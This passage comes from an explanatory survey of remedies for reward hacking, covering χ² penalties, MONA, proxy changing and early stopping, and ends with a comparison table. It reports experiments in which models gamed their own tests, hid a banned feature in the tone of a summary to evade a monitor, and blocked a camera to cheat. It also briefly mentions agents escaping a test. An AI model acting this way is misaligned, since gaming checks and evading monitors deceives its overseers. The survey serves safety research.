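| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not reported |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the χ² penalty clearly improved results in the glucose task. In the chatbot task, the "true" reward came from a larger reward model, and the small difference between the two penalties could be due to chance.

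These results probably overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, because the table reports each at the strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who cannot measure true reward could not identify that strength. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. A reference policy also limits what an agent can discover, since the guarantee excludes anything the reference policy never does. In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same definition and uses robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst case among a set of possibilities.

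### Rewarding one step at a time

Distance from a reference policy is not a measure of danger, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if high rewards follow it later. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

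Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be, made without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer. The method is meant to prevent reward hacks that combine two or more steps.

In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, regardless of how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already sorted, so code that returned its input unchanged would pass. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a hidden set of good ones.

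In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed nationality through the summary's tone, which let it score above 0.4 without triggering the monitor. The MONA model stayed at about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions. The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the first model to hide nationality in the tone, since the model did so even when the researchers accidentally rewarded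 it for mentioning nationality.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

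Perfect approval is unrealistic, so Heath replaced it with approval from trained classifiers. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe with more training.

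Approval also must not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, so the programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited. That judgement is less secure now that agents have escaped a test and attacked another company.

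MONA also makes an agent less dependent on its self-model. Since training ignores later rewards, it needs no estimate of what the agent will do next, so the inflated forecasts of Q-learning can't distort it. But the overseer still has to forecast what the agent will do, and one who overrates its reliability will approve of putting a job off, just as the overconfident agent did. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers judge an action by how they would finish the task themselves. That could repeat the error in the three-cards game, where the model estimated the value of a first move from how other players would continue.

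### Consistent preferences, new proxies and stopping

Neth considers three responses that do not depend on a particular training method. The first is to stop writing down a utility function and only require consistent preferences, so that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If preferences obey a full set of such axioms, a theorem shows that they maximise some utility function. But an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone. Requiring it to learn people's preferences as well does not avoid the problem, because that is as hard as learning their utility function.

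The second response is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can reach the best feasible state if the proxy always contains the features where extra resources add the most and the least true utility, and the other features stay fixed. In the example of happiness and beauty, suppose happiness is at 4 and beauty at 2. A small amount of extra resources would then add four times as much beauty as happiness, so the agent should shift resources towards beauty until the two are equal. This requires people to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The proof also relies on Compactness, which excludes any utility function with a lower limit.

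The third response is to optimise a proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This is like early stopping in reinforcement learning, but people need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Neth finds this approach plausible for public policy, where governments can often reverse course. But harm may appear late or in something nobody measures, and a fall in utility may have another cause, such as a natural disaster. If the optimiser is an AI system, it must also let people switch it off. Neth thinks ensuring this is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every state.

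### Matching remedies to failures

Some remedies address errors in an agent's forecasts and others address errors in its objective. MONA's overseer does part of both jobs.

| Failure | Remedy | Main assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-looking option has a lucky score | Bayesian shrinkage | The prior and error model are right | Proof; estimates closer to repeat results in 167 experiments at Meta |
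| A later self abandons the plan | Commitment device | The person foresees the lapse | Economic models; gym members seemed not to foresee it |
| A model expects to act like the agents it learned from | Retraining on its own actions | It sees real outcomes and tries every action | Proof in the limit; two small experiments |
| Extreme proxy scores hide large costs | Quantilisation | The base is safe and the proxy omits only costs | Proof; beat full optimisation in three tasks but imitation in only one |
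| One reward model overrates an option | Ensemble with cautious scores | The models' errors are mostly independent | Statistical argument; separate value estimates helped in most Atari games |
| Optimisation leads to unfamiliar states | χ² penalty on states and actions | The proxy works under a good reference policy | Proof; beat the reference policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations |
| Several steps combine to exploit the reward | MONA | An overseer can judge each step without seeing outcomes | Three small experiments; weak results with learned approval |
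| The proxy omits something valuable | Changing the proxy or stopping early | People can tell when true utility falls | Proofs under strong assumptions; simulations of early stopping |
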